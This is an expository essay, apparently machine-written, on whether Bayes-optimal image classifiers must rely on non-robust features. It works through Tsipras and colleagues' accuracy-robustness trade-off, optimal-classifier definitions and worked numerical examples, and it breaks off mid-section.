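# Whether a Bayes-Optimal Classifier Must Rely on Non-Robust Features, and What That Implies for the Limits of More Data

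## What the question asks and the terms it uses

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "panda". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Classifiers that make very few mistakes on ordinary inputs can fail on almost every input altered in this way. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructed a data distribution on which every very accurate classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Researchers have since argued over whether real data are like that. If they are, no amount of training data will produce a classifier that is both as accurate as possible and as robust as possible. If they aren't, the conflict between accuracy and robustness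 that researchers see in practice has some other cause, which may be fixable.

### One altered photograph

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked the image classifier GoogLeNet by adding 0.007 to, or subtracting it from, each of the numbers that encode a photograph. For GoogLeNet, that is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result, in which the label changes from panda to gibbon.

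The pattern of pluses and minuses does the work. For each number in the image, Goodfellow and his co-authors calculated whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer that training tries to reduce), and moved it that way:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Such a small change can matter because its effects add up across the input. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of $n$ input numbers by a weight and adding up the products. If the weights have average size $m$, shifting every input number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This total grows with $n$, which is large for a photograph, even though each number still shifts by only $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that this fragility does not require a deep network.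 They tested logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Accuracy, attacks and two kinds of optimal classifier

A data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ gives the probability of every pair of an input $x$ and a label $y$. Two labels, $-1$ and $+1$, are enough for the definitions. The standard accuracy of a classifier $f$ is the share of unaltered inputs that it labels correctly:

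$$\mathrm{Acc}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[f(x)=y].$$

To talk about robustness one also has to say what the attacker may do. This is the threat model, and it usually allows every perturbation $\delta$ whose size is at most $\varepsilon$ in a stated norm. The two common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_n^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. They can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Changing all of them by 0.007 gives a perturbation of size 0.007 in $\ell_\infty$ and about 2.7 in $\ell_2$. Changing only one of them, by 1, gives a perturbation of size 1 in both norms. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a small budget can therefore make only the first of these changes, and an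 $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 1 can make only the second.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for all }\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

Changing nothing is one of the allowed perturbations, so robust accuracy never exceeds standard accuracy.

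The Bayes-optimal classifier is the one with the highest standard accuracy possible on the distribution. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the label is $+1$ given the input $x$, it answers $+1$ where $q(x)>\tfrac12$ and $-1$ where $q(x)<\tfrac12$. It still makes errors where the input does not determine the label.

The robust-optimal classifier has the highest robust accuracy possible for a distribution and a threat model. Papers also call it the adversarial Bayes classifier or, as in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019), the r-optimal classifier. It cannot be found one input at a time. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) explain in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* that the robust error at $x$ depends on what the classifier predicts at every point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. By their formula, the chance of an error is $1-q(x)$ if $x$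 lies more than $\varepsilon$ inside the region labelled $+1$, and $q(x)$ if it lies that deep inside the region labelled $-1$. If $x$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, the chance is 1, because the attacker can obtain whichever label is wrong. A robust-optimal classifier therefore benefits from placing its boundary where there are few data, even if that means moving it away from the line where $q(x)=\tfrac12$.

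A population trade-off exists when no classifier attains both the highest standard accuracy and the highest robust accuracy on the distribution. Finding one robust-optimal classifier with poor standard accuracy does not establish a trade-off, because the same problem can have several robust-optimal classifiers, and another might also have the highest standard accuracy. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) includes examples in which robust-optimal classifiers differ in standard accuracy.

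### When the optimal classifier must rely on a feature

A feature is any property that one can compute from the input. A feature that predicts the label is robust if it stays predictive under every allowed perturbation, and non-robust if some allowed perturbation can erase or reverse its relationship with the label. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on both the data and the threat model, which defines the allowed perturbations.

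"Must rely" can then have an exact meaning. Take the most probable label given all the features, and compare it with the most probable label given the robust features alone. The non-robust features are indispensable if the two labels differ for a positive share of inputs (leaving aside ties, where either label is as good). In symbols, with $f^*$ for the Bayes-optimal classifier and $f_R$ for the best classifier that sees only robust features, the condition is $\Pr[f^*(x)\neq f_R(x)]>0$, and the standard accuracy lost by ignoring the non-robust features is

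$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|2q(x)-1|\cdot\mathbf{1}\{f^*(x)\neq f_R(x)\}\big].$$

An example shows how this differs from merely being informative. Suppose the two labels are equally common. A robust feature $r$ takes the values $\pm1$ and matches the sign of the label for 90% of inputs. A non-robust feature $n_1$ takes the values $\pm0.01$ and matches the sign of the label for 80% of inputs, and its errors are independent of $r$'s errors. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon=0.02$ can flip the sign of $n_1$ but not of $r$.

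When the two features disagree, the odds for the label that $r$ indicates start at 9 to 1, and $n_1$ multiplies them by 1/4, which leaves 9 to 4. The disagreement lowers the probability that $r$ is right from 90% to 69%, but never changes the most probable label. The optimal classifier can therefore ignore $n_1$ without losing accuracy, even though $n_1$ adds information.

Suppose there is a second non-robust feature, $n_2$, that is just like $n_1$ but has independent errors. When both disagree with $r$, which happens for 10% of inputs, the odds become 9 to 16 and the most probable label flips. Using all three features raises standard accuracy from 90% for $r$ alone to 92.8%, so a Bayes-optimal classifier must use both non-robust features. But an attacker who sets both of them against the true label reduces that classifier's accuracy to zero, while a classifier that uses only $r$ keeps its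 90%.

Testing weak features one at a time would have missed this. The difficulty is general, as Peña and Nilsson show in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*. Adding features can never raise the lowest achievable error, but any ranking of feature subsets by error that respects this constraint occurs under some distribution, so finding the best subset of a given size requires an exhaustive search. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes finding the smallest feature set that is optimal for classification from finding all features relevant to the label. When $r$ and $n_1$ are the only features, $n_1$ is relevant to the label but is not in the smallest optimal set.

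A non-robust feature may also add no information. Suppose that $n_1$ equals $0.01\,r$ for every input that occurs. A classifier that predicts the label from $n_1$ has a standard accuracy of 90%, the same as one that predicts it from $r$. Both are Bayes-optimal, but only the one that uses $r$ is robust. Finding that a trained network relies on $n_1$ therefore doesn't show that the best possible classifier would have to.

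### Where no data occur

The two classifiers in the last example disagree only on inputs where $r$ and its copy have opposite signs, which the distribution never produces. Bayes optimality doesn't constrain how a classifier labels inputs that never occur, because standard accuracy averages only over those that do. An attacker who perturbs an input will often create one that the distribution would never produce.

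The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an example of this with data on a line segment in a larger space. In two dimensions, let the inputs be the points $(\lambda,0)$ with $\lambda$ uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and let the label be the sign of $\lambda$. A vertical boundary through the origin classifies every input correctly. So does a boundary tilted until it almost lies along the segment, since it still crosses the segment only at the origin. Both classifiers therefore have a standard accuracy of 100%. But if the tilted boundary passes within 0.01 of every input, an $\ell_2$ attacker with $\varepsilon=0.01$ can push each input across it by moving the input off the segment, so its robust accuracy is zero. The vertical boundary has a robust accuracy of 99% against the same attacker.

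Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, choose a good extension by giving each point outside the data the Bayes-optimal label of the nearest point inside it. They prove that this rule keeps its full standard accuracy as long as the perturbed input is at least as close to the original input as to any data of the other class, and that no equally accurate classifier can be robust over a strictly larger region around every input. If inputs of different classes always lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart (a form of separation), the rule withstands every perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ and there is no population trade-off.

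"The Bayes-optimal classifier is not robust" can therefore mean that every Bayes-optimal classifier is fragile or that only some are. In the example with two weak features, all eight combinations of feature values occur in the data, and every Bayes-optimal classifier gives them the same labels and is fragile. On the line segment, some Bayes-optimal classifiers are fragile and others are not. Only the fragility of every Bayes-optimal classifier is a limit that no amount of data can lift.

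### Four sources of an observed trade-off

Suppose an experimenter trains two classifiers, and the more robust one is less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. The last two both concern the learner, and the definition of robust error needs to be added to the list.

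The distribution and the threat model together may rule out a classifier that has both the best standard accuracy and the best robust accuracy, as with the two weak features. Infinite data would not help in that case, because the optimal classifiers are already defined using the full distribution. A different norm or a smaller $\varepsilon$ might help. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) calls its own title question "ill-posed" because the limits on robustness depend on the dataset, the attacker's strength and the metric. For natural images, Bubeck and colleagues count human vision as evidence that a robust classifier with a low error rate exists. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than trained models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people are not sensitive to. Human vision therefore makes it plausible that good robust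 classifiers exist, but it does not show that they match the highest standard accuracy.

A finite-sample gap is a loss of standard or robust accuracy that arises because the classifier was learned from a limited sample. This is the most hopeful explanation for a trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy, because infinite data would close the gap. A robust classifier may need far more examples than an accurate one, so a finite-sample gap can produce a trade-off at every sample size tried so far and still disappear in the limit of infinite data.

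The term "learner" covers the model class, the optimisation and the computation. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, splits the excess error of a trained classifier over the Bayes-optimal one into two parts. The estimation error is the gap between the trained classifier and the best one in its model class, and it goes to zero as the data grow. More data does not reduce the approximation error, which is the gap between the best classifier in the class and the Bayes-optimal one. Goodfellow and colleagues had made a similar point about robustness. They argued that a shallow linear model cannot stay constant near its training points and also assign different outputs to different points. A deep network can represent such a function, though nothing guarantees that training will find it.

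Standard training also doesn't favour the robust extension where data are absent. Adversarial training does, because it fits the classifier to worst-case perturbed versions of the training inputs. A small change of method sometimes does too. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by a majority among the $k$ closest of $n$ training points. As $n$ grows, it reaches Bayes-optimal accuracy if $k$ grows without limit but $k/n$ shrinks to zero. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that to converge to the robust nearest-point rule, $k$ must grow faster than $\log n$, because the majority has to be right throughout a region and not just at typical inputs. If $k$ grows more slowly, there are distributions on which the classifier reaches full standard accuracy in the limit but never becomes robust in their sense, even with unlimited data.

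More data does not provide more computing power either. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task that an efficient algorithm can learn to standard accuracy, and for which a moderate number of examples contains enough information to learn a robust classifier. But to learn a robust classifier, any algorithm that uses statistical queries, meaning estimates of averages over the data, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. Most known learning methods work this way, including the gradient descent used for neural networks. The task is artificial, so the proof shows that computation can be the obstacle to robustness, but not that it is the obstacle for images.

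The definition of robust error can create or remove a trade-off. Robust accuracy, as used here, compares the prediction on the altered input with the label of the original. Liu distinguishes this from comparing that prediction with the classifier's prediction on the original input, or with the true label of the altered input, and warns that mixing the three has led to claims that only seem to contradict each other. In the example with two weak features, attacking an input labelled $+1$ produces feature values whose most probable label is $-1$, so $-1$ is the Bayes-optimal answer. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* requires an adversarial example to keep its true class, and on inputs that occur it identifies the true class with the most probable label. By that definition, the classifier with zero robust accuracy has no adversarial examples among the eight possible inputs. Infinite data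 would allow more precise measurement of either quantity but would not determine which one matters. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) proposes a robust error that disregards failures near the class border, which it calls "reasonable gullibility".

### Eight cases that separate the sources

In most experiments, all four sources are present at once. Eight cases help to separate them, because in each one researchers know or control something that is usually hidden. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, the distribution is a formula, so anyone can calculate what the best classifiers do, and neither scarce data nor a poor learner can be the cause. Two Gaussian classes, which are clouds of points with a bell-shaped spread, allow the same calculation for different attacks and so show the effect of the threat model. Researchers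 can test the learner with synthetic faces from a generator whose optimal classifier is known. If that classifier is robust and a trained network is not, the distribution is not the cause.

The optimal classifier for real photographs is unknown, so the evidence is less direct. Experiments with relabelled images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, test whether non-robust features carry information about the label, as they must to be indispensable. Measurements of the distances between classes in image datasets give evidence on whether the distribution allows a robust boundary at the usual $\varepsilon$.

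The amount of data matters in problems where a robust classifier provably exists but takes more examples to learn. It also matters in practice for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on hundreds of millions of images, where any remaining trade-off between accuracy and robustness is harder to attribute to a small sample. Some proposals change the definition of robust error, rather than the data or the learner, by counting only perturbations that keep the true label.

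## A distribution on which every accurate classifier is non-robust

In the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues built, a classifier can predict the label from two kinds of features. One feature is fairly reliable, and a small perturbation cannot change what it indicates. The others each predict the label barely better than chance but are very reliable together, and a small perturbation can reverse what they all indicate.

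The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1$, equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite with probability $1-p$. The other $d$ features are independent and normally distributed, with a mean that leans slightly towards the label:

$$x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

When $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, each weak feature has a mean of $+0.03$ in one class and $-0.03$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, so its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The published paper uses $p=0.95$ as its running example. *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version, used $p=0.7$. The choice of $p$ changes the numbers but not the form of the result.

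Averaging makes the weak features useful. The average of $d$ independent features keeps the mean $\eta y$, but its variance shrinks to $1/d$. The sign of the average therefore matches the label with probability

$$\Pr\big[\mathcal{N}(\eta,1/d)>0\big]=\Phi(\eta\sqrt d),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Once $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt d$, as it is in the example, this is at least $\Phi(3)$, or 99.87%. Ten thousand features that are each barely better than a coin toss together beat the one that is right 95% of the time.

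An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon=2\eta$ can subtract $2\eta y$ from every weak feature, changing each by 0.06. This moves their mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$ and reduces the accuracy of the average from 99.87% to 0.13%. The attacker cannot flip the sign of the first feature, because turning $+1$ into a negative number requires a budget of more than 1. The example depends on the choice of norm, since the same perturbation has size 6 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

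### Why no classifier escapes

The failure of one classifier would not settle much, since a cleverer rule might combine the features in a way that resists the attack. Theorem 2.1 of the paper excludes this. For any $p$ from ½ up to but not including 1, a classifier with a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon\ge2\eta$.

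The proof needs only the attack just described. The attack gives the weak features of examples with label $+1$ and $x_1=+1$ exactly the distribution that weak features have under the label $-1$. The attacked examples are therefore indistinguishable from unattacked examples with label $-1$ and $x_1=+1$, so any classifier answers $+1$ equally often on both. Since that answer is correct for the attacked examples and wrong for the unattacked ones, the classifier's accuracy on the former equals its error rate on the latter.

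What remains is to count how common each kind of example is. Let $e_{s,t}$ be the classifier's error rate on unattacked examples with $x_1=s$ and label $t$. Its standard error is

$$\tfrac12\big[p\,e_{+,+}+(1-p)\,e_{-,+}+(1-p)\,e_{+,-}+p\,e_{-,-}\big],$$

because $x_1$ agrees with the label with probability $p$. The attack swaps the labels that go with each set of weak features but leaves $x_1$ alone, so agreement becomes disagreement and the two weights change places. The accuracy under this attack is

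$$\tfrac12\big[(1-p)\,e_{+,+}+p\,e_{-,+}+p\,e_{+,-}+(1-p)\,e_{-,-}\big].$$

Each weight in the second expression is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the matching weight in the first, so the accuracy under attack is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the standard error. Robust accuracy cannot be higher than this, because the attacker can choose any perturbation within the budget, including this one. An attacker with a budget above $2\eta$ can use the same attack, which completes the proof.

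With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so each additional percentage point of standard accuracy lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%. The bound is tight at 95% standard accuracy, because a classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. "Accurate" in this theorem therefore means more accurate than the robust feature alone.

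The argument applies to any kind of classifier, including a linear rule, a deep network or a classifier that answers partly at random. The attacker needs to know only the true label, not the classifier, so the same set of altered inputs defeats every accurate classifier. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this might help explain transferability, the common observation that adversarial examples made for one trained model also cause errors in others.

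Later papers sometimes describe the result more narrowly. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, say that it shows low standard error and low robust error to be incompatible "over all linear classifiers". They group it with a result by Nakkiran that does concern linear classifiers, and contrast both with their own analysis of unrestricted classifiers. If this description were right, the trade-off would come from the choice of model class, and a richer class might remove it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, instead list the Tsipras construction among the cases where no accurate classifier is consistent with the perturbed data, and Nakkiran's among those where the model class is too limited to contain the true classifier.

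### The Bayes-optimal rule in numbers

The Bayes-optimal classifier adds up the evidence from every feature. The evidence from one feature is the logarithm of how much more probable its value is under the label $+1$ than under $-1$. For $x_1$ this is $x_1\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a weak feature with value $x_i$ it is

$$\frac{(x_i+\eta)^2-(x_i-\eta)^2}{2}=2\eta x_i.$$

The features are independent given the label, and the labels are equally common, so the most probable label is

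$$f^*(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(x_1\log\frac{p}{1-p}+2\eta\sum_{i=2}^{d+1}x_i\Big).$$

With $p=0.95$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, the first feature contributes $\log 19\approx2.94$ in one direction or the other. The weak features contribute a normally distributed amount with mean $18y$ and standard deviation 6, so they usually decide the answer. The rule is right when the total has the sign of the label, which happens with probability

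$$0.95\,\Phi\Big(\frac{18+2.94}{6}\Big)+0.05\,\Phi\Big(\frac{18-2.94}{6}\Big)\approx99.95\%.$$

Under the attack with $\varepsilon=2\eta$, the mean contribution of the weak features becomes $-18y$, and the accuracy falls to

$$0.95\,\Phi\Big(\frac{-18+2.94}{6}\Big)+0.05\,\Phi\Big(\frac{-18-2.94}{6}\Big)\approx0.6\%.$$

The theorem's ceiling for a classifier this accurate is 1.0%. The calculation ignores changes to $x_1$, which matter less as $d$ grows. The rule can avoid this problem by using the sign of $x_1$ instead of its value, which makes no difference on unaltered inputs.

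Ignoring the weak features would lower standard accuracy by 4.95 percentage points, so a Bayes-optimal classifier must use them. Every combination of weak feature values can occur under either label, so all Bayes-optimal classifiers agree on essentially every input that the attack produces. Choosing a different one therefore doesn't improve robustness.

A weaker attacker changes the picture a good deal. With $\varepsilon=\eta/2$, the attack halves the mean contribution of the weak features to $9y$, and the Bayes-optimal rule keeps a robust accuracy of 97.0%. To find the best robust accuracy that any classifier could have, notice that subtracting $\eta y/2$ from each weak feature produces a distribution of the same kind with $\eta/2$ in place of $\eta$. No classifier can beat the Bayes-optimal rule for that new distribution, which is

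$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(x_1\log19+\eta\sum_{i=2}^{d+1}x_i\Big)$$

and has an accuracy of 97.9% on it. Since this rule's score rises with every weak feature, no other perturbation within the budget hurts it more. It is therefore robust-optimal, and 97.9% is the highest robust accuracy possible.

The same method gives the values at $\varepsilon=\eta$, where the attacker can make the means of the two classes equal, so the weak features carry no information. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the robust-optimal rule on unaltered inputs.

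| Attacker's budget | Robust accuracy of the Bayes-optimal rule | Robust accuracy of $x_1$ alone | Highest robust accuracy possible | Standard accuracy of the robust-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% | 95% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| $\eta/2$ | 97.0% | 95% | 97.9% | 99.89% |
| $\eta$ | 66.9% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| $2\eta$ | 0.6% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

There is a population trade-off at every budget above zero, but at $\eta/2$ it is small. The robust-optimal rule loses 0.06 points of standard accuracy and gains 0.9 points of robust accuracy. Showing that a trade-off persists with infinite data therefore doesn't establish its size, which here depends on how $\varepsilon$ compares with $\eta$.

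Let $z$ be the sum of the weak features divided by $\sqrt d$, so that its standard deviation is 1. Both optimal rules predict the sign of $x_1$ unless $z$ has the opposite sign and $|z|$ exceeds a threshold, and they differ only in that threshold. It is 0.49 for the Bayes-optimal rule and 0.98 for the robust-optimal rule at $\varepsilon=\eta/2$. The robust-optimal threshold grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\eta$.

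Morris and colleagues prove that, for unrestricted classifiers, the distance between the robust-optimal and Bayes-optimal boundaries within any bounded region is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, or a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it may have corners. Their theorem assumes continuous densities, so it does not cover the two-valued $x_1$, but the threshold in the example also moves roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$ while $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\eta$. The constant depends on the distribution, so such a bound is compatible with a drop in accuracy from 99.95% to 0.6% at $\varepsilon=2\eta$.

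### A variant in which neither kind of feature suffices

In the original construction, the weak features alone give 99.87% accuracy, and the first feature adds less than 0.1 percentage points. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, consider this misleading because it suggests that a classifier could be close to optimal using only non-robust features. They built a variant with seven independent features, each matching the sign of the label with probability 0.8. Four take the values $\pm0.01$ and three take the values $\pm1$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon=0.02$ can flip the small features but not the large ones.

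Since all seven are equally reliable, the Bayes-optimal rule is a majority vote. It is right when at least four features are right:

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom7k\,0.8^k\,0.2^{7-k}\approx96.7\%.$$

A majority vote of the three robust features is right 89.6% of the time. A majority vote of the four non-robust features, with ties broken by a coin toss, is also right 89.6% of the time. The highest standard accuracy therefore requires both kinds. However, an attacker can set all four non-robust features against the label. Those four are a majority of the seven, so the Bayes-optimal rule has zero robust accuracy. The vote of the three robust features keeps its 89.6% accuracy under attack and is robust-optimal.

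Wang and colleagues mistakenly give the two accuracies as 94.4% and 88.0%. They calculate the probability of error by multiplying the number of ways to choose four features out of seven by the probability that four given features are all wrong. This counts any outcome with five or more wrong features several times. With the corrected figures, robustness lowers accuracy by 7.1 points instead of 6.4, which doesn't change the conclusion.

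They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with two internal representations, one meant to resist attacks and one meant to be sensitive to them. Its standard accuracy was 95.2% with both, 91.1% with the robust one and 94.7% with the non-robust one. These results point the same way as the variant, though adding the robust representation to the non-robust one raised accuracy by only half a point. The "robust" representation was also not very robust, with 21.7% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255. The figures describe what one training method extracted from the images, which need not be what the optimal classifier would use.

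### What standard and adversarial training learn

Theorem 2.1 limits what any classifier can do. Theorem 2.2 concerns which classifier training produces, and this is the part of the paper that really is about linear classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues analyse a soft-margin support vector machine, which computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the features and chooses the weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x)\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2.$$

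The first term penalises examples that the classifier gets wrong, or gets right by too small a margin, and the second keeps the weights small. $\lambda$ is chosen so that the weight vector has length 1. The expectation is over the whole distribution, so the learner in effect has unlimited data. For $\eta\ge4/\sqrt d$ and $p\le0.975$, the paper proves that the resulting classifier has standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1% at $\varepsilon\ge2\eta$.

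The weak features all have the same distribution, so the best solution gives them equal weights, and only their scaled sum $z$ matters. At $\eta=4/\sqrt d$, $z$ has mean $4y$ and standard deviation 1. The feature $x_1$ is wrong at least 2.5% of the time. If the classifier put more weight on $x_1$ than on $z$, $z would often fail to make up for those errors, and the average penalty over all examples would exceed 0.0004. Using $z$ alone keeps the penalty below 0.0004, so the best classifier gives $z$ at least as much weight as $x_1$. As a result, $z$ determines the prediction more than 99% of the time, and an attacker who reverses $z$ controls the prediction.

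Adversarial training changes the objective. The worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation lowers the margin of a linear classifier by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the penalty becomes

$$\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds $\eta$ to the margin on average, but an attack can subtract $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is at least $2\eta$, the attack can remove at least twice what the feature adds, so the best weight under attack is zero. The resulting classifier uses only $x_1$ and has accuracy $p$, with or without an attack, for every $\varepsilon<1$. Even with unlimited data, standard training does not produce a robust classifier on this distribution. Changing the training objective makes the classifier robust but lowers standard accuracy by about five points when $p=0.95$.

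Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same threshold in real images by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a level set by $\varepsilon$, whereas the standard classifier also used weakly correlated pixels. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.2, the standard classifier was right on about 15% of test images and the adversarially trained one on about 75%. The researchers then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added weaker ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

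They also caution that in a finite sample, some pixels correlate with the label by chance, and standard training uses those correlations too. More data would remove this part of the reliance on weak pixels, but not the part that comes from real correlations. In the constructed distribution, all the correlations are real.

### Standard accuracy and the size of the training set

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on the full CIFAR-10 dataset against $\ell_\infty$ attackers of increasing strength and found that standard accuracy fell. It was 92.2% with standard training, and with adversarial training it was 89.6% at $\varepsilon=2/255$, 86.5% at $4/255$ and 79.6% at $8/255$. Robust accuracy at $8/255$ rose from zero to 41.9%. Including unaltered images in half of each training batch raised standard accuracy at $8/255$ to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%, so the loss wasn't simply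 due to the absence of unaltered images from training. The drop in standard accuracy was smaller on MNIST, where it was 99.3% with standard training, 99.4% with adversarial training at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 97.4% at $\varepsilon=0.3$.

They also varied the number of training examples. With few examples, adversarial training sometimes raised standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. They compare this benefit to that of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples so that a model learns to disregard the alterations. With many examples, adversarially trained networks had lower standard accuracy than ordinary ones, and they interpret this as support for their theory.

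The constructed distribution does produce a crossover of this kind. Take $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$ again, and let a learner estimate the mean of each weak feature from $n$ examples and use the estimates as weights. Each estimate has an error of about $1/\sqrt n$, and the accuracy of the weighted sum is roughly

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\eta^2}{\sqrt{\eta^2+1/n}}\right).$$

A classifier that uses the weak features is about 81% accurate when trained on 100 examples and about 98% accurate when trained on 1,000, compared with 95% for a classifier that ignores them. Robust training would therefore improve standard accuracy on the small sample and reduce it on the large one.

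The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the crossover could also appear on a distribution that has no population trade-off. Any constraint that keeps a learner from fitting noise can help when there are few examples, and the loss of standard accuracy with more examples could be a finite-sample gap that closes at sample sizes larger than the curve covers.

Raghunathan and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from similar curves. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on training sets of different sizes and found that the gap in standard error between adversarial and standard training shrank as the sets grew. They took this to suggest that the trade-off would disappear with infinite data. They also give a regression problem in which the true function is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet training on perturbed copies of a finite sample can still raise the standard error. A loss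 of standard accuracy therefore does not show that the distribution makes the loss unavoidable.

But a gap can keep shrinking without approaching zero. On the Tsipras distribution with $\varepsilon=2\eta$, the gap between well-trained standard and robust classifiers would settle at about five points. Over any finite range, a curve that eventually levels off at a small positive value can look just like one that eventually reaches zero, so neither set of curves settles what happens with infinite data. The two sets are also compatible, since the gap could widen as the training set grows from very small sizes and then narrow.

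### How far the infinite-data claim reaches

For this distribution, the trade-off persists even with infinite data. This follows from Theorem 2.1, whose proof does not involve sample size, so the claim does not depend on the curves. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves a similar result for simplified transformers that learn each new task from examples in their input. On a family of tasks with normally distributed classes, adversarial training can lower standard accuracy even in the limit of infinite data.

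Tsipras and colleagues vary in how confidently they extend the claim to real data. In the earlier version, they asked whether the loss of standard accuracy in robust models is inevitable and answered that it is. In the abstract of the published paper, they still state without qualification that there is an inherent tension between standard accuracy and robustness. But the published title has "may", and in a later revision they conclude that the two goals "might" be fundamentally at odds and that their analysis "potentially explains" the losses seen in practice. They also make the theorem's scope explicit, writing that they had implicitly assumed, for this particular task, that no classifier exceeds 99% on both standard and robust accuracy. Real benchmarks may admit such a classifier, and they say only that there is no concrete evidence that people are one.

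In one place, Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the trade-off is probably common because such a simple setting can produce it. This inference is weak, because a simple example shows only that the trade-off can happen. How often it happens depends on whether real data share two properties that the example needs. The first is a lack of separation between the classes, which lets a perturbation of size $2\eta$ make examples of one class look like ordinary examples of the other. The second is that $p$ is below 1, so the first feature sometimes disagrees with the label. If it always matched, a classifier that used it alone would be perfectly accurate and robust, however informative the weak features were.

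## Two Gaussian classes and the choice of attack

Tsipras and colleagues proved their result for one distribution and one kind of attack. To see how much the attack matters, one needs a distribution whose optimal classifiers are easy to work out for any norm and budget. Two Gaussian classes of the same shape have this property. Suppose the labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common and

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu,\,I).$$

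The positive class is centred at the vector $\mu$ and the negative class at $-\mu$. Within each class, every feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, so both classes spread by the same amount in every direction.

### The two optimal rules

Each feature contributes evidence of $2\mu_i x_i$, by the same calculation as for the weak features of the Tsipras distribution. The Bayes-optimal rule adds up this evidence and takes the sign:

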